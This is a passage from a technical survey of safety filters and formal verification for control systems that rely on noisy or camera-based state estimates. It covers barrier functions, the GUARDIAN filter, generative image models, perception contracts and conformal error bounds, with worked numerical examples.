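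Yet u = 2 satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the interval. At 0.95, a positive command lowers b, but F + Gu is still positive, at 0.46 − 0.37 = 0.09. At 1.05, F is −0.10, but the command raises b and brings the sum to 0.33. A filter that takes the worst F and the worst G separately combines the F from 1.05 with the G from 0.95, although the plant can't be at both states at once. Boxes around the joint state (x, e) caused the same kind of conservatism in reachability.

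To keep G and F linked, Tan and colleagues consider the set of all pairs (G, F) that the possible states produce. Each pair imposes one linear constraint on the command u, so there are infinitely many constraints. They prove that replacing the set with its convex hull leaves the permitted commands unchanged. If the hull is a polytope, linear-programming duality turns the constraints into a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every step. A similar method works if the hull is an ellipsoid. For other shapes, the filter has to enclose the hull in a polytope or an ellipsoid, which brings back some conservatism. The filter also has to recompute the hull whenever the estimate changes. If no command is safe for every possible state, this method has no solution either.

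### GUARDIAN

All these filters need an error bound from another source. The filter in *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) computes part of that bound at run time. It protects a plant whose state estimate comes from a neural network, when an attacker may have altered each network input by up to a known amount.

At each step, the filter forms a box containing every original input that an attack could have turned into the one it received. Bound propagation then computes a set containing every estimate the network could produce from that box. The filter widens this set by a bound on the network's error on unattacked inputs. The designer has to supply that bound, because bound propagation only shows how far an attack can move the estimate.

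The other half of the filter is a Hamilton-Jacobi value function V, computed in advance for the true state and the worst disturbance. V ≥ 0 means some sequence of commands keeps the plant safe. The filter accepts the controller's command if V stays nonnegative after one step from every possible state. Otherwise, it issues the command that maximizes the lowest of those values.

What if that lowest value is still negative? The safety theorem covers this case for plants with a single input. Suppose that, near the edge of the safe region, pushing the command in one direction never lowers V at any of the possible states. The true state is safe, so some command would keep it safe. The filter doesn't know which one, but it can push the command to its limit in the helpful direction, and this is at least as good for the true state. The theorem needs two assumptions:

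- Near the edge of the safe region, V is smooth, and any convex set of states has one direction of command that never lowers V. The designer can check this in advance.
- Whenever the filter has to intervene, all the possible states and their successors lie in that region near the edge. This depends on the current estimate, so the filter has to check it at run time.

Together, these assumptions exclude errors so large that an aircraft might be near either side of the runway, where steering right could either prevent a crash or cause one. The argument about two directions does not apply to systems with several inputs. Rober and colleagues say that the method may still work in practice for such systems, but they do not prove it.

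The filter was tested on the taxiing benchmark, with the 10 m runway limit, steering of at most 12° and attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.021. The attacked aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. In one stretch, the set of possible states extended beyond the runway's edge. The filter applied full right steering there, and all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the observations stayed safe. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds available. For larger plants, computing the value function on a grid is the bottleneck.

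Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with the barrier methods on a plant with one state variable and the safe set |x| ≤ 1. The sensor is much less accurate near the lower edge of this set. According to the sensor's equation, noise of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 near x = −0.95 but by about 0.02 near x = 0.95.

| Filter | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier | safe, overcautious | no solution |
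| Robust barrier, fixed gains | safe, overcautious | left the safe set |
| Robust barrier, adapted gains | left the safe set | left the safe set |
| GUARDIAN | safe | safe |

The fixed gains have to be cautious enough for the edge of the safe set where the state estimate is inaccurate, so they are more cautious than necessary at the edge where it is accurate. At a noise level of 0.2, the estimate near the first edge can be wrong by about 0.75, which is most of the distance from the centre of the safe set to its edge.

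This comparison comes from the GUARDIAN paper itself and uses one plant with a constant worst-case error. The paper doesn't report the gains it used for the robust barrier functions, and those gains determine how cautious the filter is and how much error it tolerates. The failures match the known weaknesses of each method, but one example can't show how often they would occur elsewhere.

### Limited commands

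Most of the barrier conditions above can require a command that the actuator can't deliver. If the scalar plant's command can't exceed 0.15 in magnitude, x grows from any starting point above 0.75 whatever the controller does, because 1.2x − 0.15 is then larger than x. No filter can therefore protect the whole set |x| ≤ 1. A filter has to intervene earlier, while the available commands can still stop x from growing.

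Backup barrier functions use simulation to extend a small set of states known to be safe into a larger region. The designer supplies the small set and a backup controller that keeps the plant in it without exceeding the command limits. The larger region consists of all states from which the backup controller brings the plant to the small set within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. The filter always has a permitted command in this region because it can switch to the backup controller.

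Cosner and colleagues combined this idea with the measurement-robust margin on their Segway. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out that the margin covers the error in the current state but not its effect on the prediction. The filter has to start its simulation at x̂, while the real plant starts at x and the backup controller would keep receiving new, imperfect estimates. The paper's method therefore puts an envelope around the simulated trajectory, wide enough to contain the true one, and requires the whole envelope to be safe. The paper proves that a permitted command always exists and keeps the true state safe. The proof assumes bounded sensor noise, an estimator with a known error bound and an exact plant model with no disturbance.

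### Estimating only what the condition needs

A safety filter doesn't always need the full state. For a linear plant with a linear safety limit, the barrier condition depends on the state only through z, a weighted sum of the state variables. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows how to estimate z directly, which can work even when the measurements don't determine the full state. The method needs only a bound on how far the estimate can exceed z, because an estimate that is too low makes the filter more conservative, not unsafe.

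Their example is an aircraft whose sideslip angle has to stay within 0.25°. The aileron command affects the sideslip only through its second derivative, so the barrier condition is recursive. The filter first defines b₁ = ḃ + α₁b and then requires

ḃ₁ + α₂b₁ ≥ 0

The paper's two measurements do not detect one motion of the aircraft, a combination of sideslip, roll and yaw that decays as exp(−1.39t). With α₁ and α₂ set to 2 and 4, this motion contributes to z, so the filter needs an observer with one internal variable, and no observer can make the error decay faster than the undetected motion does.

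If the designer sets α₁ to 1.39 instead, the hidden motion cancels out of ḃ + 1.39b, because its contribution to b has a derivative equal to −1.39 times itself. The filter can then compute z from the current measurements alone, so it needs no observer. In simulation, both designs kept the sideslip within the limit under a command that would otherwise have caused a sideslip of 1.45°.

The measurements in this example have no noise and the model is exact. With noise, the second design would pass each reading's error into z, because it has no observer to average successive readings. The one-sided margin would then have to cover that error at every step instead of shrinking to zero.

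## What if the sensor is a camera read by a neural network?

Safety filters need a bound on the estimation error. An engineer can start from the data sheet for a gyroscope, but a camera's data sheet doesn't help much, because most of the error arises in the network that reads the images. To bound that error, verification would have to account for every image the camera could take in a given state. No equation h(x) gives those images, because they also depend on the light, the weather and whatever else is in view.

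Many verifiers model image uncertainty by letting each pixel change by a small amount. Katz and colleagues point out that this omits changes such as lighting and skid marks. The network's error can also differ a lot between neighbouring states. As the taxiing aircraft rolls forward a few metres, a painted dash of the centreline may leave the picture, leaving the network with less information. In bad weather the error may be large. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows a simulated scene in which a detector misses the vehicle ahead.

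Some verifiers replace the camera with an image-generating network whose outputs they can bound. Others leave the images out and assign each true state a set of possible estimates.

### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a generator G(x, z), which produces an image from the state x and a few latent variables z that stand for everything else that changes the image. Feeding the generated image into the perception network and controller gives a single network from (x, z) to the command. For the taxiing benchmark, this network has four inputs (position, heading and two latents), while the original has 128 pixels. Bound propagation works on it as on any state-feedback network, with z treated as bounded sensor noise.

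Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They trained it to produce images that a second network would mistake for the simulator's, while training the second network to tell the two apart. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the generator's convolutional layers didn't suit most verification tools.

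The method divides the state space, with positions up to 11 m from the centreline and headings up to 30° either way, into 16,384 cells. For each cell, branch and bound finds the smallest and largest steering command over all latents and all states in the cell. The verifier moves the cell under those commands and marks every cell the result touches. A starting cell is safe if no chain of marked cells leads off the runway.

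Katz and colleagues map the certified cells but don't give a percentage. The certified cells cover every position on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The uncertified cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards. Many of these are unsafe, because even with perfect estimates, an aircraft near the edge that points 30° outwards drifts about 2 m before the steering turns it back. When the aircraft starts with a heading within 10°, the computed set shrinks to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

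The proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the aircraft's camera takes, using only the allowed latents. The generator was trained with two latents, each between −1 and 1, but images near the ends of that range had visible flaws, so Katz and colleagues verified only the range ±0.8, or 64% of the latent square. To check the generator's fidelity, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. That test can't detect problems with images from other weather or times of day, which they left to future work.

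### Tighter sets for the same generator

The method of Katz and colleagues is loose because, as in the scalar loop, it ignores the link between state and command. It pairs the largest heading in a cell with the largest steering command, although the controller steers against the heading. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) preserves this link by bounding the generator, controller and plant together. It also bounds several steps at once. On the taxiing benchmark, the earlier method's set settled at 661 cells. The new method's one-step version reached 383 cells in 51 hours of computation, and its two-step version reached 240 cells in 3,955 hours.

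They also introduced the emergency-braking problem used in CLIPPER's tests, in which a car must stop short of an obstacle. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, and the controller issues 20 commands per second. The one-step version couldn't prove any cell safe. A car at 0.3 m/s moves 1.5 cm per step, but the method rounds the result out to whole cells, which are 60 cm wide. The computed set therefore advances one cell per step until it reaches the obstacle.

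Bounding three steps at once verified 2,669 cells. A slower controller was easier to verify. At 5 commands per second, 3.5% of the cells stayed undecided, compared with 38.7% at 20, although slightly more cells were unsafe at the slower rate.

### One image per state

A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range is right for them, and a wide range makes the computed sets grow. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables, so the model generates exactly one image for each state. Training penalises pixel differences between the real and generated images, with more weight on the parts that matter for control. It also penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the two images.

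The verifier then tightens its bounds by splitting the set of starting states. In a closed loop it isn't obvious which variable to split. For example, a cart's speed doesn't show in a single image or appear in a limit on the angle of the pole it balances, but it determines where the cart will be in later images. Geng and colleagues choose the variable that makes the controller's actions diverge most. The table gives the share of starting states still undecided when time ran out.

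| Task | State variables | Time (s) | Action-guided splitting | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 2 | 400 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 400 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 800 | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| Braking | 4 | 800 | 55.6% | 61.0% |

The rule helps only with four variables. In the braking task, two of them are the brake's strength and the car's deceleration without braking. Neither is visible to the camera, yet 53% of the splits were made on them. For all but the smallest starting sets, most of the remaining looseness came from the image model and controller, not from the plant.

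The first version of Geng and colleagues' paper, posted in December 2025, made a claim about the system with the original camera. They measured the largest gap between runs with camera images and runs with generated ones, and computed a conformal bound on it that holds for 95% of random starts (the next section explains such bounds). They then widened the final reachable sets by that bound.

| Task | Bound on the gap | Successful cells certified, model only | With the bound added |
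|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |
| Cart with a pole | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |

The pole has to end within 12° of upright, or 0.21 radians, so a bound of 0.093 uses almost half of that. The 95% applies to starts drawn from the whole region, so it isn't a guarantee for each certified cell. The current version of the paper certifies only the loop with the image model and leaves transfer to the real system for future work.

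The camera in these tests is a simulator that produces one image per state, so a model without latent variables can represent it fully. Outdoors, the same state produces different images at noon and at dusk, which a deterministic model cannot represent.

### Latents with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latents but ties each one to a physical quantity. For a colour version of the braking benchmark, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. The state determines the layout of the image, and the latent rescales and shifts its brightness and colours. The model has about 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million in the GAN it replaces. Its images are also closer to the simulator's, scoring 0.82 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49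 for the GAN's.

The proof holds for every sun altitude in the range and allows the altitude to change at every step, 20 times a second, although it stayed constant during the training runs. Allowing these changes is sound but conservative, like treating a constant bias as noise that changes at every step. The proof doesn't cover fog, rain or an unfamiliar vehicle because they are outside the latent set.

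Akinwande and colleagues first use simulation to search each cell for crashes. They then try forward bounds, splitting, bounds over several steps at once, and finally backward analysis from the collision states. They ran this procedure on the GAN from Cai and colleagues and on their own colour model.

| Braking benchmark, 10,000 cells | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
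| Cai and colleagues, grey GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 (at 10 commands per second) |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |
| Stopping distance alone | about 3,770 | about 3,300 | about 2,900 | none |

The last row applies the stopping-distance argument from the section on reachability to every cell. The simulated car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when the command is zero, and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. About 3,770 cells are therefore safe whatever the network does, and about 3,300 contain states that even full braking could not make safe, so whether a cell is safe depends on the network in only about 2,900 cells.

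Cai and colleagues verified fewer cells than can be decided from the stopping distance alone. Akinwande and colleagues' result on the grey GAN is an advance because it decides all 2,900 cells that depend on the network. On the colour model, their procedure resolved over 80% of all cells but only about 1,100 of those 2,900. Nearly all the undecided cells were ones they had not yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

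The complete result for the grey GAN covers little more than one image per distance. The generator was trained with four latents drawn from a standard normal distribution, but both groups verified it only for latents within ±0.01. The chance that four random draws all land in that range is about four in a billion.

The more accurate perception network was also harder to verify. The colour result uses a convolutional network with an average distance error of 0.38 m. Akinwande and colleagues trained an attention-based network of the same size as the one released with the benchmark. Its error is only 0.17 m, but in ten GPU-hours the procedure verified 10 cells with it, compared with 120 for the convolutional network. Akinwande and colleagues have not verified the benchmark with the released network. They state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, and that no formal guarantee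 connects it to the camera.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract leaves out the images. It is a function M that assigns to each true state x a set of estimates, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and scene it covers, the perception system's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the loop stays safe even if the controller receives the worst estimate in M(x) at every step.

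The second condition is an ordinary reachability problem with state-dependent noise. If the true state x lies in the set computed for one step, the estimate lies in M(x) by conformance, so the next state lies in the set computed for the next step. The sets M(x) don't have to be centred on x. If a network always reports the heading 5° too high, M(x) can be narrow and centred 5° above the true heading, whereas a bound on the size of the error would have to allow 5° in both directions.

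A group at the University of Illinois developed the idea. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), the centre of each set is a piecewise linear function learned from data. The method chooses the set's size and shape so that the loop stays safe, then measures how well the set fits the network's real outputs.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, work in the opposite order and take the size from the data. They sample states and scenes, run the perception system on each, and fit the centre by regression. A second regression fits a radius that is large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples. If a share p̂ of n samples falls inside, the true share p satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

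p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For a gap of one percentage point and δ = 0.001, this takes about 34,500 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a set chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the set to those same samples. Testing the fitted set on new samples would fix this.

When the reachable set computed with M lies partly outside the safe region, the algorithm splits the starting states and drops scenes in which the estimates are far from the truth. It then fits a new, usually smaller M to the remaining scenes and tries again. If some reachable set lies entirely outside the safe region, the algorithm reports a counterexample. The final result is a proof and a map of the conditions it covers.

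### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from over 2 km away at 10 m/s. The aircraft's state has six variables. A network finds key points of the runway in each image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The scene has two variables, the strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

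After 12 refinements, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions for which every computed reachable set stayed inside the approach corridor. The contract contained 92.4% of its 40,000 samples. The set excludes most dim scenes, as well as a patch of conditions close to normal daylight where glare from the sun hides the key points. It includes some fairly dim scenes because the sun makes up for the weak ambient light.

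In 30 simulated landings under the certified conditions, the aircraft always stayed in the corridor. In 10 landings under excluded conditions, it left the corridor 8 times. The refinement therefore found conditions that affect the failure rate. But 30 successes can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of just under 10% under the certified conditions.

The proof also assumes that every estimate conforms to the contract. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of estimates did, which leaves about 14 that didn't in each landing of 1,000 steps, so the theorem probably covers few of these landings. One of the 30 trajectories left the computed reachable set, though it remained safe.

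### Choosing between image models and contracts

An image model preserves the way the estimate depends on the state, and the proof covers every image in the allowed set, including those that nobody sampled. But the proof relies on the assumption that real images belong to that set, and similarity in pixels is weak evidence for it. On the taxiing benchmark, the generator that Katz and colleagues verified has a typical error of 0.041 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The best of Akinwande and colleagues' models has an error of 0.032. In the GUARDIAN experiments, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021 was enough to take the aircraft off the runway. Unlike an attacker's changes, a generator's errors aren't chosen to do harm, but the attack shows that a small pixel error doesn't guarantee a small steering error. Comparing the controller's commands on real and generated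 images, as Geng and colleagues do, is more informative.

For simple scenes, designers may not need a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds the map from state to image out of geometric transformations that a verifier can bound.

Contracts work with perception software that no current verifier can bound, such as the landing system's combination of a network and a geometric algorithm. Li and colleagues used a contract for a second system, a racing drone with 12 state variables. The drone locates itself with a particle filter, an estimator that tracks many guesses at once. The filter's error depends on earlier images as well as the current state, and M(x) can't represent the effect of earlier images. To compensate, they sampled along the planned route and required only 70% conformance. The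 drone flew safely in all 20 test runs under certified conditions and failed in 19 of 20 runs outside them.

A contract's main weakness is that it depends on the data used to build it. Li and colleagues say that their conformance figures apply only if the deployed system encounters the same distribution of states and scenes as in that data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) first proves safety for a model built from sample runs, then separately tests whether the guarantee still holds in a new environment.

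Designers can also use a contract in reverse while the machine runs, to find the states that could have produced the current estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, landed a quadcopter safely this way, while a controller that trusted the estimate failed. Miao and colleagues learn the reverse map from data and have the controller act on the riskiest state in the resulting set. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, this correction prevented 33 of the violations and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8%. They attribute the other 12 violations to imperfect conformance, where the learned set may have left out the car's true state.

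## What does a statistical error bound guarantee over a whole run?

Li and colleagues' perception contract contained most but not all of the estimates in a landing, and a safety proof requires every estimate in a run to stay within its bound. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can use recorded runs to bound the error over a whole run, without a model of the camera, the light or the noise.

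### From recorded runs to a bound

An engineer first records K calibration runs in which the true state is known, for example from a simulator or motion capture. Each run gets a score, such as the largest estimation error that occurred in it. To cover a new run with probability 1 − δ, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the p-th smallest as the bound, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 calibration runs and a target of 95%, p is 95. If the new run comes from the same process as the others, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking among the lowest 95, which makes it no larger than the 95th-smallest calibration score. This argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the errors or on how the estimator works, whereas the accuracy of a Kalman filter's covariance depends on its noise model. *Theoretical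 Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

The essential assumption is exchangeability, which means reordering the runs doesn't change their joint probability. Independent runs of the same loop under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive steps within a run usually aren't, because an estimator carries its error from one step to the next.

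Suppose the 95th smallest of the 99 scores is 0.15 and the largest is 0.21. The 95% error bound is then 0.15. The scalar controller with k = 1.9 keeps the safe set invariant for errors up to 0.158, so a new run that starts in the safe set, as the calibration runs did, stays there with probability at least 95%. The 99% bound is the largest score, 0.21, which exceeds the controller's limit. For 99.9%, p would be 100, and since there is no hundredth score, the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, which is 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

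The 95% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain that the coverage of a bound computed from one set follows a beta distribution. With 99 runs and a 95% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 40 gives a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new runs. An engineer who wants more certainty can choose a higher score as the bound. The probability that the largest of 99 scores covers fewer than 95% of new runs is 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%. In the example, choosing the largest score would again mean using 0.21.

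### One step or the whole run

Conformal prediction can also bound the error at a single step, using the errors at that step in all the calibration runs. Suppose an engineer computes a separate 99% bound for each of 100 steps. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities, so the chance that at least one bound fails is at most 100 × 1% = 100%, which guarantees nothing about the whole run. How often all 100 bounds hold depends on how the violations are spread across runs, which per-step coverage doesn't measure. If the steps were independent, all the bounds would hold in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of runs. If the violations all fell in the same 1% of runs, they would hold in 99%.

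Guaranteeing 99% coverage over a 100-step run with the union bound requires 99.99% coverage at each step, which takes at least 9,999 calibration runs. If each run's score is its largest error, 99 calibration runs are enough, regardless of how the errors within a run depend on each other.

The resulting bound is usually wider than a 99% bound for one step. For independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound grows from 0.26 for one step to 0.39 for 100 steps. If the error is instead drawn once per run from the same distribution and stays constant, a bound of 0.26 is enough for all 100 steps, although the union bound still gives 0.39.

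Using a single error bound for the whole run can also make the bound looser than necessary where the sensor is accurate. If a camera is unreliable only near one bend, the errors there set the bound everywhere.

### Error bounds that vary over the state space

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) makes the bound depend on the state. The method divides the state space into boxes. For each box, a run's score is the largest error that occurred while the state was inside it. The quantile rule then gives box i an error bound ηᵢ that a new run violates with probability at most αᵢ.

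By the union bound, a run violates at least one box's error bound with probability at most α₁ + … + α_M, where M is the number of boxes and αᵢ is the failure probability allowed for box i. The method makes these probabilities add up to the total allowance, here 5%. With seven equal shares, each box needs 99.3% coverage. A union bound over the 90 steps of the first case study would need 99.94% coverage at each step.

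A genetic algorithm chooses the boxes. It starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts through the state space, keeps the better half each round, and refills the population by combining and randomly altering the survivors. A set of cuts scores well if the error bounds are small where the machine spends most of its time. Errors early in the run count more because a reachability computation carries them forward. The algorithm can also assign a larger share of the failure allowance to a box with large errors, which lowers that box's error bound.

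The runs used to choose the boxes must not also be used to set the bounds, because fitting the boxes to those runs could make the errors in them look smaller than the errors in a new run. In the first case study, Geng and colleagues use 500 runs to choose the boxes and another 1,500 to set the bounds.

Verisig, a reachability tool for neural network controllers, then uses these bounds. Whenever the state is in box i, Verisig adds noise of up to ηᵢ to the controller's input and computes a set containing every state that could result. The true state can leave these sets only if some error exceeds its bound, so the sets contain the whole run with probability at least 95%. When a set overlaps several boxes, Verisig computes a separate branch for each box. To limit the computation, the method merges branches whose sets are close together.

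The first case study is Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the exact speed. An earlier version of the work, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), includes the comparison with a single global bound.

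| Bound on the position error | Widest reachable set |
|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 |
| Varying with time | 0.225 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |

The track is 1.8 units long, so the widest set with the single bound spans half of it. In the later paper, better tuning reduced the time-varying method's figure to 0.177. The optimised regions still gave a much smaller set, but verification with them took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-varying bound. The errors stayed within the regional bounds in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs.

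The 95% guarantee doesn't directly apply to the reachable sets in the table. The calibration runs started anywhere in an interval 0.1 wide, but the sets cover only runs that start in its middle fifth. If all the violations happened in those runs, their failure probability could be as high as 25%. Starting the calibration runs only in the middle fifth would remove this problem.

The second case study is a small racing car that takes a corner using lidar, a neural network and a particle filter. A score for the whole run, unlike a perception contract, also covers errors that depend on earlier readings. Using regions improved only slightly on the time-varying bound here. It reduced the best total area of the reachable sets from 2.469 m² to 2.456 m² and increased the verified distance from the wall from 20 cm to about 21 cm. Geng and colleagues don't report a single global bound for this car.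 The regional bounds covered 97.5% of test runs, more than the required 95%, which suggests that the union bound over regions was conservative.

### A safety filter with a calibrated margin

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use a conformal bound in a safety filter. Their method builds on barrier-value functions, which combine Hamilton-Jacobi values with barrier functions. With l(x) again the signed distance to the failure set, the value B(x, t) is the largest worst-case result that the controller can secure for

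min exp(γ(s − t))·l(x(s)), over all times s from t to the end of the horizon

where γ ≥ 0 is a design parameter. B is nonnegative exactly where the controller can keep the plant safe until the end of the horizon. A filter can enforce this by choosing commands with Ḃ ≥ −γB. The standard method evaluates B at the true state, so Jahanshahi and Chen adapt it to an estimate in four steps:

1. Each calibration run's score is its largest estimation error at the sampling times. The quantile rule turns these scores into a radius q.
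2. Between samples, the method assumes that the error grows at a rate of at most Λ|e| + w̄, where Λ and w̄ are known constants. At a time τ after a sample, the error is then at most q·exp(Λτ) + (w̄/Λ)(exp(Λτ) − 1), or q + w̄τ if Λ = 0.
3. The tightened safety margin at x̂ is the smallest value of l at any state within that radius. For an obstacle, this means enlarging it by the radius.
4. The method computes B from the estimator's equations and the tightened margin, treating the corrections from the sensor as a bounded disturbance. B then depends on x̂ alone, so the grid needs no more dimensions than in the true-state problem.

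If the filter keeps B nonnegative at the estimate, the true state is safe in every run in which the error bound holds. The true state therefore stays safe for the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the chosen failure probability, but the guarantee doesn't extend past the horizon.

In the paper's example, a simulated vehicle moves in a plane past circular obstacles of radius 2. It measures its position with noise of up to 0.1 in each direction but doesn't measure its velocity. The 500 calibration runs gave a 95% radius of 0.0742. The vehicle passed safely between the enlarged obstacles, and Jahanshahi and Chen report that more than 95% of runs were safe, without giving the exact figure.

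The constants used to bound the error's growth between samples, Λ = 0 and w̄ = 0.0146, are too small. The observer multiplies the noise by a gain of 2, so noise alone can change the error at a rate of 0.2. Because the samples are 0.02 seconds apart, a correct allowance would add only about 0.01 to the radius.

A larger problem is that the observer never corrects its velocity estimate. During calibration, random disturbances of up to 0.1 largely cancelled out. A constant disturbance of 0.1 is within the same limits, but it would take the error past the calibrated radius in about 0.7 seconds and to seven times that radius by the end of the 5-second horizon. The computation of B accounts for the worst disturbance, but it uses a radius calibrated on runs with random disturbances.

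### When the calibration no longer applies

The main objection to conformal bounds is that they apply only to runs like those in the calibration set. Different light or a worn sensor can invalidate them. So can a new controller, because it can change which states the machine visits, and the errors depend on those states.

The scalar loop shows how this can happen. Suppose the estimation error is at most 0.1 while |x| ≤ 0.5 and at most 0.3 beyond that. In calibration runs with k = 0.5 that start at zero, |x| never exceeds 0.167, so every run gives a score of at most 0.1. The controller with k = 1.9 tolerates errors larger than 0.1, so it appears safe under this bound. But with this controller, errors of 0.1 can push the state past |x| = 0.5 at the fifth step. The error can then be as large as 0.3, and the state can leave the safe set at the seventh step.

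*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the calibrated margin itself makes a safe loop unsafe. The errors are in the plant model rather than the state estimate, but the same argument applies. The true plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, the model is ẋ = u, and x must stay at or above 0. A constant command of −0.3 increases x from every start between 0 and 1, so all the calibration runs are safe. With the paper's numbers, the 90% bound on the model error is 1.34.

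A barrier filter with this margin requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. In the model, such a command pushes x away from the edge of the safe set, but in the true plant it pushes x towards the edge, and every run leaves the set within two seconds. The model error at the start of each run is at least 2.5, so the bound fails in every run, although it was supposed to hold in 90% of them.

The simplest solution is to calibrate in closed loop with the controller that will be deployed, as Geng and colleagues do with a fixed controller. In a safety filter, however, the calibrated bound is part of the controller, so changing the bound changes the runs. Jahanshahi and Chen record runs with their filter switched on, recompute the radius, and repeat until it converges. In their example the command cancels out of the error equation, so changing the filter has no effect on the scores. They don't prove that the radius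 would converge for other plants.

Closed-loop calibration also requires running a controller not yet shown to be safe and knowing the true state during those runs. A simulator allows both, but it may differ from the real machine. Waite and colleagues leave for future work calibration under a different controller and the transfer from simulation to a deployed system.

Another reply is to add a margin for the shift. If changing the controller can raise any run's score by at most J, then the old bound plus J is valid for the new controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues estimate J from how sensitive the trajectories are to the controller. Let r be the margin in the current controller, q the bound measured with it, and κ the largest change in a run's score per unit change in the margin. The new margin r′ then has to satisfy

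r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

With r = 0.2, q = 0.15 and κ = 0.3, the smallest solution is 0.162. The controller can therefore become less cautious, but by less than the new measurements alone would suggest. After each update, the method records new runs and repeats the calculation.

One experiment used a simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles, with a coverage target of 90%. A bound from a single calibration covered 66.8% of runs. Recalibrating in each round without a margin for distribution shift raised coverage to 87.2%, and adding the margin raised it to 99.8%. The experiment shows that the bounds can fail, but not that their failure causes collisions, because the robot avoided the obstacles in every run with all three methods.

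The theorem assumes known limits on how quickly the outputs of the true plant, its model and the controller can change with their inputs. The sensitivity constant derived from these limits grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the margin can become useless on long runs. For estimation errors, the method would also need a limit on how quickly the error changes with the state. No finite limit exists in the scalar example above, because the error can jump from 0.1 to 0.3 at |x| = 0.5.

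The first version of the method, in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), deals with pedestrians who react to a car. It assumes similar limits and also assumes that the designer already knows a margin large enough to make the first controller safe.

Weighted conformal methods weight each calibration run by the ratio of its probability under the new conditions to its probability under the calibration conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that this ratio is hard to evaluate when the data have many dimensions. The paper avoids estimating the ratio by using it as the setting that controls how far a new controller may depart from an initial one, which it assumes is safe.

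A statistical error bound still requires data from the light and sensor conditions in which the controller will run. In the Mountain Car study, the network was trained on images with different levels of contrast, and Geng and colleagues then blurred the images in the test runs. The guarantee held because they had blurred the calibration images too. It wouldn't cover a kind of blur that appeared only after deployment.

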